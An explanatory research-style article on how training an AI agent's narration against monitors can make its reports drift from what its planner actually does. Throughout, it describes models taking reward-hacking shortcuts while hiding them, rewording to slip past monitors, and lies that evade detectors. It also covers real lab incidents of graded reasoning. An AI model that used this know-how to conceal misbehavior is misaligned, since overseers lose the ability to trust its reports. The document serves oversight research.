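# How training on approved explanations can separate an AI agent's narration from what its planner does

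## Agents that plan in one part and explain in another

A hybrid agent is an AI system that chooses its actions with one component and describes them in words with another. The planner chooses the actions. It may search through possible futures, or it may be a neural network trained to output movements directly. The narrator, usually a language model, produces text that describes or justifies what the planner does. The two may be separate programs or may share the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a single network. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads the narration to find unwanted behavior.

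Suppose a delivery robot works on an industrial site where the fastest route to some addresses crosses a loading yard. The site's managers have closed the yard to robots, but the planner's reward counts only quick deliveries. On 20% of trips, the planner sends the robot across the yard. Each crossing is a shortcut, meaning an unwanted way of earning task reward. The safety staff cannot watch the robot all day, so most of what they know about the yard comes from the line or two the narrator writes about each trip.

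The planner holds much more information than fits in a line or two. Many planners use a learned world model, a network that predicts what an action will lead to. The world model in Song and Cai's *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) predicts the next state for each candidate action and estimates whether the action is valid, how risky it is and how much it will be worth later. Their system is a borderline case of a hybrid, because a language model reads these predictions and makes the choice. A plan log is a machine record of the candidates, predicted outcomes, scores and final choice. For one delivery, it might show the yard route at six minutes with a score of 0.91 and the ring road at eleven minutes with a score of 0.74.

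### Why builders add a narrator

*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation methods for robots, argues that a planner's account of its own decisions is valid only for a reader who already knows the robot's internal model intimately. Few passengers or safety officers know it that well, so giving them the planner's log would not give them a valid explanation.

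Explanations in words are meant to help passengers, engineers and human supervisors. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) wanted passengers to accept the car, anticipate what it would do, and be able to tell it their preferences. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's Lingo-1, a driving model that answers questions, lets engineers judge how well the model understands a scene and find what needs improving. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, also lists debugging as a reason for explanations, along with trust and responsible deployment. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) describe some robot policies as meant to run under the oversight of a person who monitors the robot's intent and steps in when that intent is wrong.

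These purposes require different kinds of explanation. Kim and colleagues distinguished rationalizations, which justify behavior after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state. They argued that a rationalization can win acceptance but is much less useful to someone trying to understand what causes the car's behavior. In the case of the delivery robot, a soothing sentence would be enough for a customer, but the safety staff need to know about the yard.

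### Text before the action

In a text-first agent, the language component receives the camera images and the instruction and writes a subgoal or a piece of reasoning. The planner takes that text as part of its input and outputs a movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) works this way at two levels. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, an orchestrating model may look up the weather and write "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", which a separate action model turns into motion. The action model can also write its own intermediate steps and add them to its context before it moves. Google DeepMind says that people can inspect these traces to predict the robot's next steps, and it expects this to help trust and safety. Its later model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, also plans the task and passes motor execution to whichever action model the builder supplies, and it can explain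 its thinking and actions.

In such an agent, the planner's use of the words as input could tie them to the action. Trinh and colleagues tested this in DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They corrupted the instruction by swapping object names, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They then compared the model's performance when it reasoned from the corrupted instruction with its performance when they replaced that reasoning with the text it writes for the correct instruction. The correct text raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, which shows that the text did steer the arm, but the rate was still 38.0 points lower than with everything intact. The setting made this effect easier to produce, because all ten tasks take place in one scene and, with the instruction corrupted, nothing else in the input named the right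 goal.

Most agents have more to go on. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the usual text-first policy as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

where o is the observation, z the text and a the action. The observation appears in the last factor too, and that is the loophole. The planner can read the road or the map directly and give the text little or no weight. In the strictest form of the tie, the last factor would be p(a | z), with the action depending on the observation only through the text. One would check this by overwriting the text: change "keep lane" to "turn right" and the vehicle should turn right.

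Feeding reasoning text to a planner does not guarantee that the planner relies on it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1. They found that changing the meaning of the reasoning changed the planned path little compared with blanking the cameras. The driving company Motional describes a design with a much tighter link, CW-Net, in which the final decision-making stage acts only on human-readable concepts such as "Close to Cyclist". If that description is accurate, camera input can affect braking only through those concepts, which also means the car can respond only to what its list of concepts can express.

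In the delivery robot, a text-first narrator might write "take the ring road" and pass that to a planner that also receives the map. If the planner has learned in training that the yard is quicker, it may send the robot across the yard anyway.

### Text after the action

A text-after agent works in the opposite order. The planner chooses, the agent records the choice, and the narrator turns the record into prose. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a narrator for a simulated rover that drills for ice. The rover's planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each option by simulating many continuations. The planner outputs the order of drill sites, the route, the timing risks and the simulated runs. A language model then uses those outputs and the mission documents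 to answer scientists' questions, and it can rerun the planner under different conditions.

With GPT-5.4 as the narrator, 90.9% of the assistant's responses were faithful to the planner's outputs, against 26.7% for the same model without tools or documents. Such agreement is easiest to get for facts such as the length of a trip. The assistant gave inconsistent answers about why the path took a certain turn. When the researchers rephrased a question about how the planner weighs ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the right formula and sometimes invented a rule in which uncertainty only breaks ties. Its prompt also forbids terms such as value estimates and reward functions. This is sensible for an audience of planetary scientists, but it also keeps the quantities the planner used to compare its options out of the text.

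The narrator can draw on the planner's internal state instead of a log. In the 2018 driving system, the controller computes an attention map that marks the parts of the image that can influence its output. In one version, Kim and colleagues fed those regions directly to the narrator. In the other, they gave the narrator its own map and penalized it for departing from the controller's. Both versions also gave the narrator the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. But the example sentences came from people who watched driving videos and explained them as a driving instructor would. The researchers pointed out that nobody could supply the controller's true reasons.

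In the most extreme case, the narrator has no access to the planner. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recorded only the agent's states and actions, fitted a decision tree to imitate the agent, and gave a language model the tree's rules for the current situation. This reduced invented facts compared with giving the model the raw states and actions. But the explanations can at best be true to the tree, which only imitates the agent. Lay participants also struggled to recognize invented facts, which is a problem if lay readers are the monitors.

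In all these versions, the planner influences the explanation, but how well the explanation reflects the planner depends on the record and how the narrator uses it. Changing the explanation does not change the plan unless somebody builds a way for it to do so, so rewriting the sentence about the yard does not take the robot out of the yard.

### Text and action from shared weights

Here one network computes an internal representation from the images and the instruction, then uses it to produce both words and movements. During training, errors in either adjust the same weights. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) states the hope behind the design, that producing the action and its rationale in the same forward pass (one run through the network) eliminates mismatches between them.

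X-Humanoid's *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) shares much of its processing between explanation and action. A language model writes out its reasoning about the task. The system then compresses the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network once the text is complete, into a vector. A generator uses that vector to produce predicted video and robot movements together, and the text, video and action errors all train the shared representation. The words and movements therefore have a common origin, but the vector can carry information to the generator that never appeared in the text.

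Joint training can also produce simple mismatches between plan and action. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model on a weighted sum of two errors, one for predicting the written plan and one for predicting the demonstrated actions given that plan. Neither error measures whether the actions the model generates reach the goal it wrote down. The model could write that it would pick up the soup, then grasp the cream cheese instead. The researchers warn that at worst it pursues an entirely different subgoal.

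The arrangements overlap in practice. DeepThinkVLA writes its text first and also uses one network for text and action, so either arrangement could link its text to its actions. In a delivery robot with shared weights, the representation might encode that the yard is open and fast, and the movement output might use that fact while the word output omits it. The architecture allows this, but how often it happens would have to be measured.

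### Faithful text and the three rates

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. For a hybrid agent, a narration is plausible when it convinces its reader and faithful when it reports what determined the planner's action. If a delivery agent crosses a yard and then reports "Went round by the gate because of traffic", its narration is plausible but false. If it reports only "Parcel delivered in six minutes", the narration is true but still not faithful, since it leaves out the yard.

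The same distinction applies to a chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working toward an answer. This text can improve the answer without reporting how the model reached it. Foutter and colleagues note that even text perfectly consistent with a policy's action can be a rationalization, because the policy may compute the action along a path that bypasses the text.

Nobody can read the planner's reasons directly, so it helps to measure three rates that people can check. The shortcut rate is the share of episodes in which the planner takes the shortcut, based on evidence other than the narration, such as the robot's position record. The disclosure rate is the share of those shortcut episodes whose narration mentions the shortcut. The flag rate is the share of all episodes that the monitor marks as suspect. If the monitor flags every episode with a disclosed shortcut and no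 others, the flag rate equals the shortcut rate times the disclosure rate.

The figures below are invented, for 1,000 trips in each case.

| | Crossings | Crossings mentioned | Shortcut rate | Disclosure rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 160 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| The planner mostly avoids the yard | 20 | 16 | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| The narrator mostly omits the yard | 200 | 16 | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |

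A manager who follows only the flag rate would see the same tenfold improvement in both of the lower rows, but in the last row the robot drives exactly as before. This loss of the link between the narration and the planner's behavior is called decoupling, and it means that one can change without the other.

### How judging text changes it

Reinforcement learning on text repeats one small step many times. The trainer gives the narrator an input, such as the log of a yard crossing, and samples several narrations. A person, a model or a fixed rule scores each one. In a common version of the method, the trainer subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the weights to make narrations above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose three of four narrations mention only a prompt delivery and score 1, while the fourth mentions the yard and scores 0. The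 average is 0.75, so the first three end up with +0.25 each and the fourth with −0.75. The narrator then becomes less likely to mention the yard when it gets a similar log. If the scorer had rewarded mentioning the yard, the same method would have made the narrator more likely to mention it.

Optimization pressure is any training or selection step that makes some narrations more likely because of how somebody judged them. It does not have to involve reinforcement learning. For example, an engineer applies it by trying ten prompts and keeping the one that draws the fewest complaints.

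In experiments, penalizing a language model's reasoning text has produced models that kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it. In those models, the text was at least part of how the model reached an answer. A hybrid agent's narration may play no part in choosing the action, in which case penalizing the words has no obvious way to improve the planner. If the builders of the delivery robot train its narrator to satisfy the safety staff, the robot might stop crossing the yard, or it might keep crossing without the staff hearing about it. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a narrator with its own weights by training its text on a monitor's judgments and measuring the shortcut and disclosure rates before and after.

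## Finding which training signals reach the narrator

The safety staff judge the delivery robot's text, and whether the robot stops crossing the yard depends partly on which weights those judgments change. A builder can find out by tracing each judgment to the weights it changes.

1. List every person, model and rule that reads the narration, or reads something with the narration inside it. Include customers who rate a delivery and engineers who compare versions of the agent.
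2. Write down what each of these judges can see besides the text, such as camera footage, the plan log or the delivery time.
3. Record what each judgment does. It may add a number to a reward, remove an example from a dataset, or decide which saved version goes into service.
4. Follow that effect to the weights, and note whether the planner uses any of them.
5. Test the answer. Save the complete training state and a batch of episodes, run one update with the text score, then go back and run the same update with the text score set to zero. The weights that differ between the two runs are the ones the score reaches.

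Step 5 compares two updates because many training algorithms carry momentum from earlier batches, which moves weights even when the current batch alone would not. The test cannot detect judgments that take effect between training runs, so the builder has to rely on the record from step 3 for those. The finished list for the delivery robot might look like this.

| Judge | What the judge sees | What the judgment does | Weights it changes |
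|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | Narration | Lowers the narrator's reward after a flag | Narrator |
| Delivery timer | Trip time | Sets the planner's reward | Planner |
| Customer | Narration and trip time | Trains a reward model that scores the whole agent | Both |
| Engineer | Weekly flag rate | Chooses which saved version to install | Both, by replacing them |

### Scores on the text itself

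A training signal reaches the narrator most directly when it is calculated from the narrator's words. A monitor reads each sampled text, and the trainer subtracts its suspicion score from the reward. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained language models against several such scores. One came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. The researchers subtracted this score from the reward and also added it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The reward makes the sampled output more or less probable, while the loss term sends a correction back through every layer that produced the activations, including any that the planner also uses.

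Format rewards are easy to overlook because they seem unrelated to content. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and one for the right layout, which includes a reasoning passage of at least 100 characters. Zhou and Tao deducted 0.5 unless the passage had at least 200 characters and 40 words. Neither rule checks whether the passage is true, so under a rule like this the robot's narrator could earn its point with a passage on an unrelated subject.

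Human preference ratings also reach the narrator directly. A rater picks the better of two texts, and training makes texts like it more probable. Agarwal and colleagues argue that language model training overemphasizes plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. Their argument applies even more strongly to a hybrid agent, because a rater who sees two narrations of a trip can judge which is clearer or more reassuring but cannot tell which one matches the planner without the plan log.

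Builders do not always know that they are scoring the text, and AI companies have graded reasoning text by accident.

### Routes without a score on the text

Training can still shape the narrator's text after that text is taken out of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model's final answers to look good can also change its chain of thought if the same weights produce both. If human raters see the chain of thought while they judge the answer, it may also influence their ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings carries the influence into later training even if it never sees any reasoning.

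Korbak and colleagues also describe pressure that builds up over several training runs. Engineers use a monitor to find loopholes in a training environment, fix them and train again. They find the loopholes that the model's text reveals, so after repeated rounds, the shortcuts that remain will tend to be ones the model takes without mentioning them. This can happen even though no single run penalized the model for what it wrote.

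Even the task reward can change the text. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) scored only the final outputs of three language models, but their training update adjusted the probability of every token, or piece of text, in the sampled sequence, including the reasoning. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favored exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still writing in their reasoning about staying within it. Across three tasks, the paper's monitor flagged fewer than one in five of the responses that exploited the faulty reward. A hybrid agent could have the same problem if its trainer samples the route and the narration together and applies the delivery reward to both. Any text that often accompanies a fast crossing would become more probable, whether or not it is true.

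Filtering the training data is another indirect route, and it can affect the two components differently. In the first row of the earlier table, 200 of the 1,000 trips were crossings, and 160 of those were mentioned and flagged. Suppose an engineer discards the flagged trips and fine-tunes the agent on the remaining 840. Only 40 of those are crossings, and none of their explanations mentions the yard, so the crossing rate in the data falls from 20% to about 5% and the disclosure rate falls from 80% to zero. If the engineer fine-tunes both parts, the planner may cross less often and the narrator may stop reporting the crossings that remain. If the engineer fine-tunes only the narrator, the planner won't cross any less often.

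Filtering training data has had mixed results in experiments on language models. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a filtered set reduced shortcuts in math and coding and recovered much, but not all, of the model's real ability. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, by contrast, fine-tuning made a model more prone to shortcuts even though the labels used for filtering contained no errors. Half of the reasoning passages in the training data mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. One possible explanation is that the model picked up this way of reasoning from text attached to acceptable answers. Engineers who filter a robot's trips by outcome would therefore still have to check what the remaining narrations contain.

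Choosing a checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training, is also a judgment. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint if the chain of thought has become harder to monitor. This favors informative text if the developers measure how informative it is. An engineer who simply chooses the checkpoint with the lowest flag rate may get the one whose text leaves out the most.

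A monitor's verdict can also guide training without becoming a reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of new neurons to a language model. When the monitor flagged a response, the update changed only one of the sets. The researchers removed that set after training, which reduced shortcuts to nearly zero in their main experiment. Responses earned no extra reward for escaping the monitor. The builder's list would record the weights such a monitor changes but would not list the monitor as part of the reward.

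### When only the narrator can learn

Suppose a text-after agent has separate weights for its planner and narrator, and the trainer keeps the planner's weights fixed. On each trip, the planner chooses action a from observation o with probability π_P(a | o). The narrator then writes text z with probability π_N(z | o, a). The shortcut rate is the average of π_P(yard | o) over all trips. This average does not depend on the narrator's weights, so training those weights on scores of the text cannot change the shortcut rate, even with a more accurate monitor.

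The same holds if the planner is still learning but gets no training signal from the text score. Its own reward may change how often it takes shortcuts, but people's opinions of the narration will not.

This result depends on the planner not receiving the text. In a text-first agent, or one that stores past narrations and reads them later, new words can change what a frozen planner does because they change its input. People can also act on what they read, for example by locking the gate to the yard. Otherwise, training on the text score can change only the words.

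This can quickly mislead the staff. In an invented example, the planner crosses the yard on 20% of trips, and at first the narrator mentions every crossing. The monitor flags 90% of truthful mentions and nothing else, so it flags 0.20 × 0.90 = 18% of all trips. The trainer now gives each flagged narration a reward of −1 and every other narration a reward of 0.

A language model's output varies from sample to sample, so some narrations will leave out the yard. Suppose the trainer samples four narrations of one crossing. Two mention the yard, and the monitor flags both, giving each a reward of −1. The other two omit it and get 0. The average reward is −0.5. Measured from that average, each mention has an advantage of −0.5 and each omission has an advantage of +0.5, so the update favors omission.

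If p is the disclosure rate, the average text reward for a crossing is −0.9p, which is highest when p is zero. The robot crosses the yard on 20% of trips throughout training, so the flag rate is 0.18p. The monitor flags 9% of trips when the narrator mentions half of the crossings, and 0.9% when it mentions one in twenty. The disclosure rate falls more slowly as it nears zero because the trainer samples fewer mentions to penalize.

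A harsher penalty would not change this, and in one common version of the method it would not even speed it up. That version, which Ward and colleagues adapted, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In the example the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become −1 and +1. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. This applies when the text score is the only thing that varies within the group. If the reward has other parts, a larger penalty gives the text score more weight relative to them.

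The narrator can avoid the penalty by leaving out the yard or by mentioning it in words the monitor tends to miss. If "took the eastern connector" avoids the penalty more often than "crossed the loading yard", training will favor the first phrase, and only someone who knows the site will understand that it refers to the yard.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed shifts in wording in a small language model that could pass coding tasks by overwriting the tests. When they penalized responses that a second model judged suspicious, the share of shortcut responses with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were weakly associated with misses by the judge (correlations of about −0.03), so neither explains much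 of the evasion. The same network wrote the shortcut and the surrounding text, so the experiment cannot show what a narrator with its own weights would do.

### When the planner learns too

Even with access to the text score, the planner may learn nothing from it. If the trainer samples several narrations of a single trip, they all describe the same action. The planner's part of the update is the correction for that action multiplied by the sum of the advantages, which is always zero when advantages are measured from the group's average. To give the planner a signal, the trainer has to compare trips that start from the same situation but take different routes. If the planner and narrator share weights, training the narration can also change the agent's movements, but nothing directs that change toward a better route.

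Suppose now that the trainer does compare different routes and gives both parts a common reward. Let g be what the agent gains from the shortcut, k the cost of misdescribing it, and L the penalty for a flag. The monitor still catches 90% of truthful mentions and never flags a hidden crossing. The average payoffs, compared with taking the ring road, are:

- g − 0.9L for crossing the yard and reporting it
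- g − k for crossing the yard and hiding it
- 0 for taking the ring road

The ring road is the best choice only if g is smaller than both k and 0.9L. Raising L makes it less attractive to take the shortcut and report it honestly, but doesn't change the reward for taking it and hiding it. If misdescribing the route has no downside, hiding the shortcut beats the ring road however large L is.

In the robot's plan log, the yard route scored 0.91 and the ring road 0.74, so g can be set at the difference, 0.17. The other numbers here are again invented, and nobody has measured k in a hybrid agent.

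| k | L | Cross and report | Cross and hide | Ring road | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0 | Cross and report |
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.73 | 0.12 | 0 | Cross and hide |
| 0.05 | 10 | −8.83 | 0.12 | 0 | Cross and hide |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0 | Cross and report |
| 0.30 | 1 | −0.73 | −0.13 | 0 | Ring road |

When k is 0.05, a penalty of 0.05 leaves the agent crossing the yard and reporting it. Raising the penalty to 1 makes hiding the crossing the agent's best choice, which leaves the staff worse off. A penalty of 1 does work when k is 0.30. A builder would therefore want to discourage misdescription before penalizing what honest narration reveals. One way is to use a training objective like the one in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which ties a model's reasoning more closely to its output.

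A large penalty can work if it is based on evidence other than the text. Suppose the staff check the robot's position record on half of all trips and apply L = 1 to any hidden crossing they find. With k still at 0.05, the payoff from hiding falls from 0.12 to −0.38 (0.17 − 0.05 − 0.5), which makes the ring road the best choice.

Ward and colleagues ran a language-model experiment that resembles the rows with low k. Their model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code, and it could cheat by replacing the test, removing one of the puzzle's constraints or changing the problem. The monitor could detect only the first of these. With a penalty for flagged responses, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the constraint in about 26% of its responses. The size of the penalty made little difference. Evading a monitor may be easier for a narrator, because it could do so by changing only its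 words, whereas this model changed its actions.

The illustration also treats the 90% catch rate as fixed, but training can change it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with similar rewards: +2 for an undetected lie, +1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. They used the detector only to label training examples, so it affected the models through a reward model trained on those labels. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. This is below the reward for the truth when t exceeds one third, so the models should then stop lying. Yet in reinforcement learning, they lied in more than 85% of responses once the catch rate fell below about 75%. The average reward didn't predict this because training could lead the models to the particular lies that the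 detector missed.

But when the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for departing from a reference model brought the lying rate close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. Because the starting model had already been trained to be honest, the penalty probably discouraged misdescription, much as k does. Training on fixed pairs of responses, without letting the model try its own, kept lying below 25% at realistic catch rates. Builders therefore have some control over the outcome, but the thresholds come from one dataset and from models of at most 8 billion parameters.

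Wong and colleagues tested the effect of exploitable errors. They simulated a monitor that was 90% accurate and made its mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to learn. Under this monitor, a shortcut earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed shortcuts at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A catch rate measured before training is therefore a poor predictor of what the monitor will catch afterward.

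They also can't tell from a falling flag rate whether the robot has stopped crossing the yard or only stopped reporting it. Zhou and Tao found the same ambiguity in language models trained on programming problems. Their monitors scored how early in its reasoning a model settled on its final answer, because the main shortcut could be written down at once. In six runs that penalized this score, the typical score was zero at the end. The models in three of those runs took the shortcut in 9% to 16% of responses, and the models in the other three took it in 88% to 94%. The second group had learned to open with generic planning and filler, which delayed the shortcut past the point the monitor checked. Runs with the same monitor and settings but different random seeds could end up in either group.

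### Graders who cannot see the facts

In the cases above, somebody penalizes an unwelcome truth. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes how narration could fail to match the facts even if graders reward only answers they believe to be true.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond and has both a planner and a narrator. A learned predictor takes the camera images and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. The planner searches for the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences earn a good rating by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. The researchers therefore imagine adding a reporter, a second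 output that uses this computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those situations and hope it also answers correctly in others. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal variables into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

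If people judge every training example correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people make even one mistake, the human simulator reproduces it, and the direct translator has a higher loss because it answers correctly. When the planner finds a way to steal the diamond that people cannot detect, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

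Suppose the safety staff grade the delivery robot's narrations against footage from a camera on the ring road. A narrator that reads the route from the planner's state would agree on most trips with one that predicts what the staff will infer from the footage. But if the robot passes the camera and then turns back through a gap in the yard fence, the two narrations would differ, and the staff would mark the true one as wrong.

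People who had only watched the videos wrote the training data for the 2018 driving narrator, so a narrator could fit that data very well by imitating what such viewers would write. The data cannot show whether the trained system worked that way.

Neither mechanism requires an intent to deceive. Training under a monitor can remove mentions of the yard from the text because the update makes penalized sentences less likely. The human simulator correctly solves the problem its trainers set. A builder who looks only for signs of an intent to deceive could miss both.

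Christiano and colleagues first consider better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the episode using inside knowledge. These labels would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but a reporter could instead imitate an ideal observer who checks every trick a person might think of. It would still fail on tricks that no person understands. AI assistants could teach the graders more, but a network may acquire some kinds of knowledge through training with much less computation than it takes to explain them to people. The graders could therefore remain behind unless the builder uses far more computation. People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case they could not use it to label the answers.

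The researchers then look for properties of the reporter itself that training could penalize, on top of wrong answers.

| What training penalizes | Why this should favor the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complex still |
| Computing time | The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating people may be cheap on the training questions |
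| Use of late results | The human simulator needs the video, which the predictor computes last | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |
| Working with many predictors | The direct translator depends on the details of one predictor | The human simulator can check for that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistent answers across episodes | The human simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | A reporter can learn to pass the consistency checks too |

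In the counterexample about late results, a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still uncertain. A reporter under pressure to answer early could stop at that point and give the wrong answer.

After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants wanted to reward answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes, even if the video stays the same. A reporter could satisfy this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Others wanted to reward answers that help a second AI system with a task. A reporter could satisfy this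 by hiding useful information in its choice of words while giving false answers.

One proposal required similar internal states to produce similar answers. The organization objected that a predictor might represent the world in sentences, where adding "not" changes the sentence slightly but its meaning a lot. Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it contained enough information to answer questions but not enough to work out what people would believe. However, the best compression might itself work by simulating human beliefs, although the organization was unsure whether any system could do that efficiently enough to be practical.

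These counterexamples show that a method can fail but don't estimate how often it would. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal once they found one coherent situation in which it failed. They were much more hopeful about penalizing computing time than about their earlier proposals, and they called their argument against consistency checks far from conclusive. The direct translator may well be the easier solution for many real planners, but good marks from graders who see only the video cannot confirm that training found it.

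The builders of the delivery robot have an advantage over the guards of the diamond because they can keep a plan log. If they grade the narrator's account of the route against the log, an answer that matches what the staff would infer from the footage loses points whenever that inference differs from the log. As long as the log is accurate, it does not matter for the route whether the narrator translates the planner's state or imitates somebody who has read the log. The log is less help in checking why the planner's network gave the yard such a high score. If it records only the score, graders have to judge the narrator's reason by whether it sounds right to them.

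## What happened when language models' reasoning text was graded

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed exposing a model's reasoning to the reward during training, mostly by accident. In each case, one network wrote both the reasoning and the answer, so the results are about language models and can be extended only by argument to a narrator that describes a separate planner.

### Google's training run

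The most detailed figures are in section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main ones. The figures come from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well, so writing about a shortcut could reduce the model's reward. Google later analyzed the run to estimate the effect.

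| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-related wording in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts the model did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Disclosure rate | 88.8% | 63.6% |

The first two rows restate a 61% fall and a 26% relative rise. The last row is 100% minus the percentage of unmentioned shortcuts.

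If the signs in the solutions rise and fall in proportion to the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would rise from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would fall from about 89 to about 80. That fall is only a tenth, but the suspicious wording fell by 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Judging this run by counting suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the shortcuts became more common.

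In a comparable run from after Google had removed the exposure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the fall in mentions, since ordinary training on the task reward would have affected both runs. But this compares only two runs, and Zhou and Tao's experiments showed that two runs can end up far apart when only the random seed differs.

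The penalty's contribution to the 26% rise is harder to determine. Reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable rewards often increases shortcuts with or without a penalty on the text, and the comparison of mentions does not separate the two effects.

### The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The company already had a policy against grading reasoning, and it discovered the problem when it built an automated system to look for it.

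The graders were language models that read transcripts of the trained model's work and produced scores used in its reward. Some graders also received the model's reasoning. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can detect misbehavior from the text, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and changed it in response to the group's main criticisms. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes the two checks behind OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI checked whether graders gave different scores when they could see the reasoning, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked the monitorability score introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2026), which stayed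 fairly constant over the affected part of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying these models. The remaining concern was about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the episodes that an affected grader scores, and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. Affected graders scored 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of episodes, or 15 in every million. (The review misplaces a decimal and gives ten times that.) The model could learn to stop mentioning a wish for power while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

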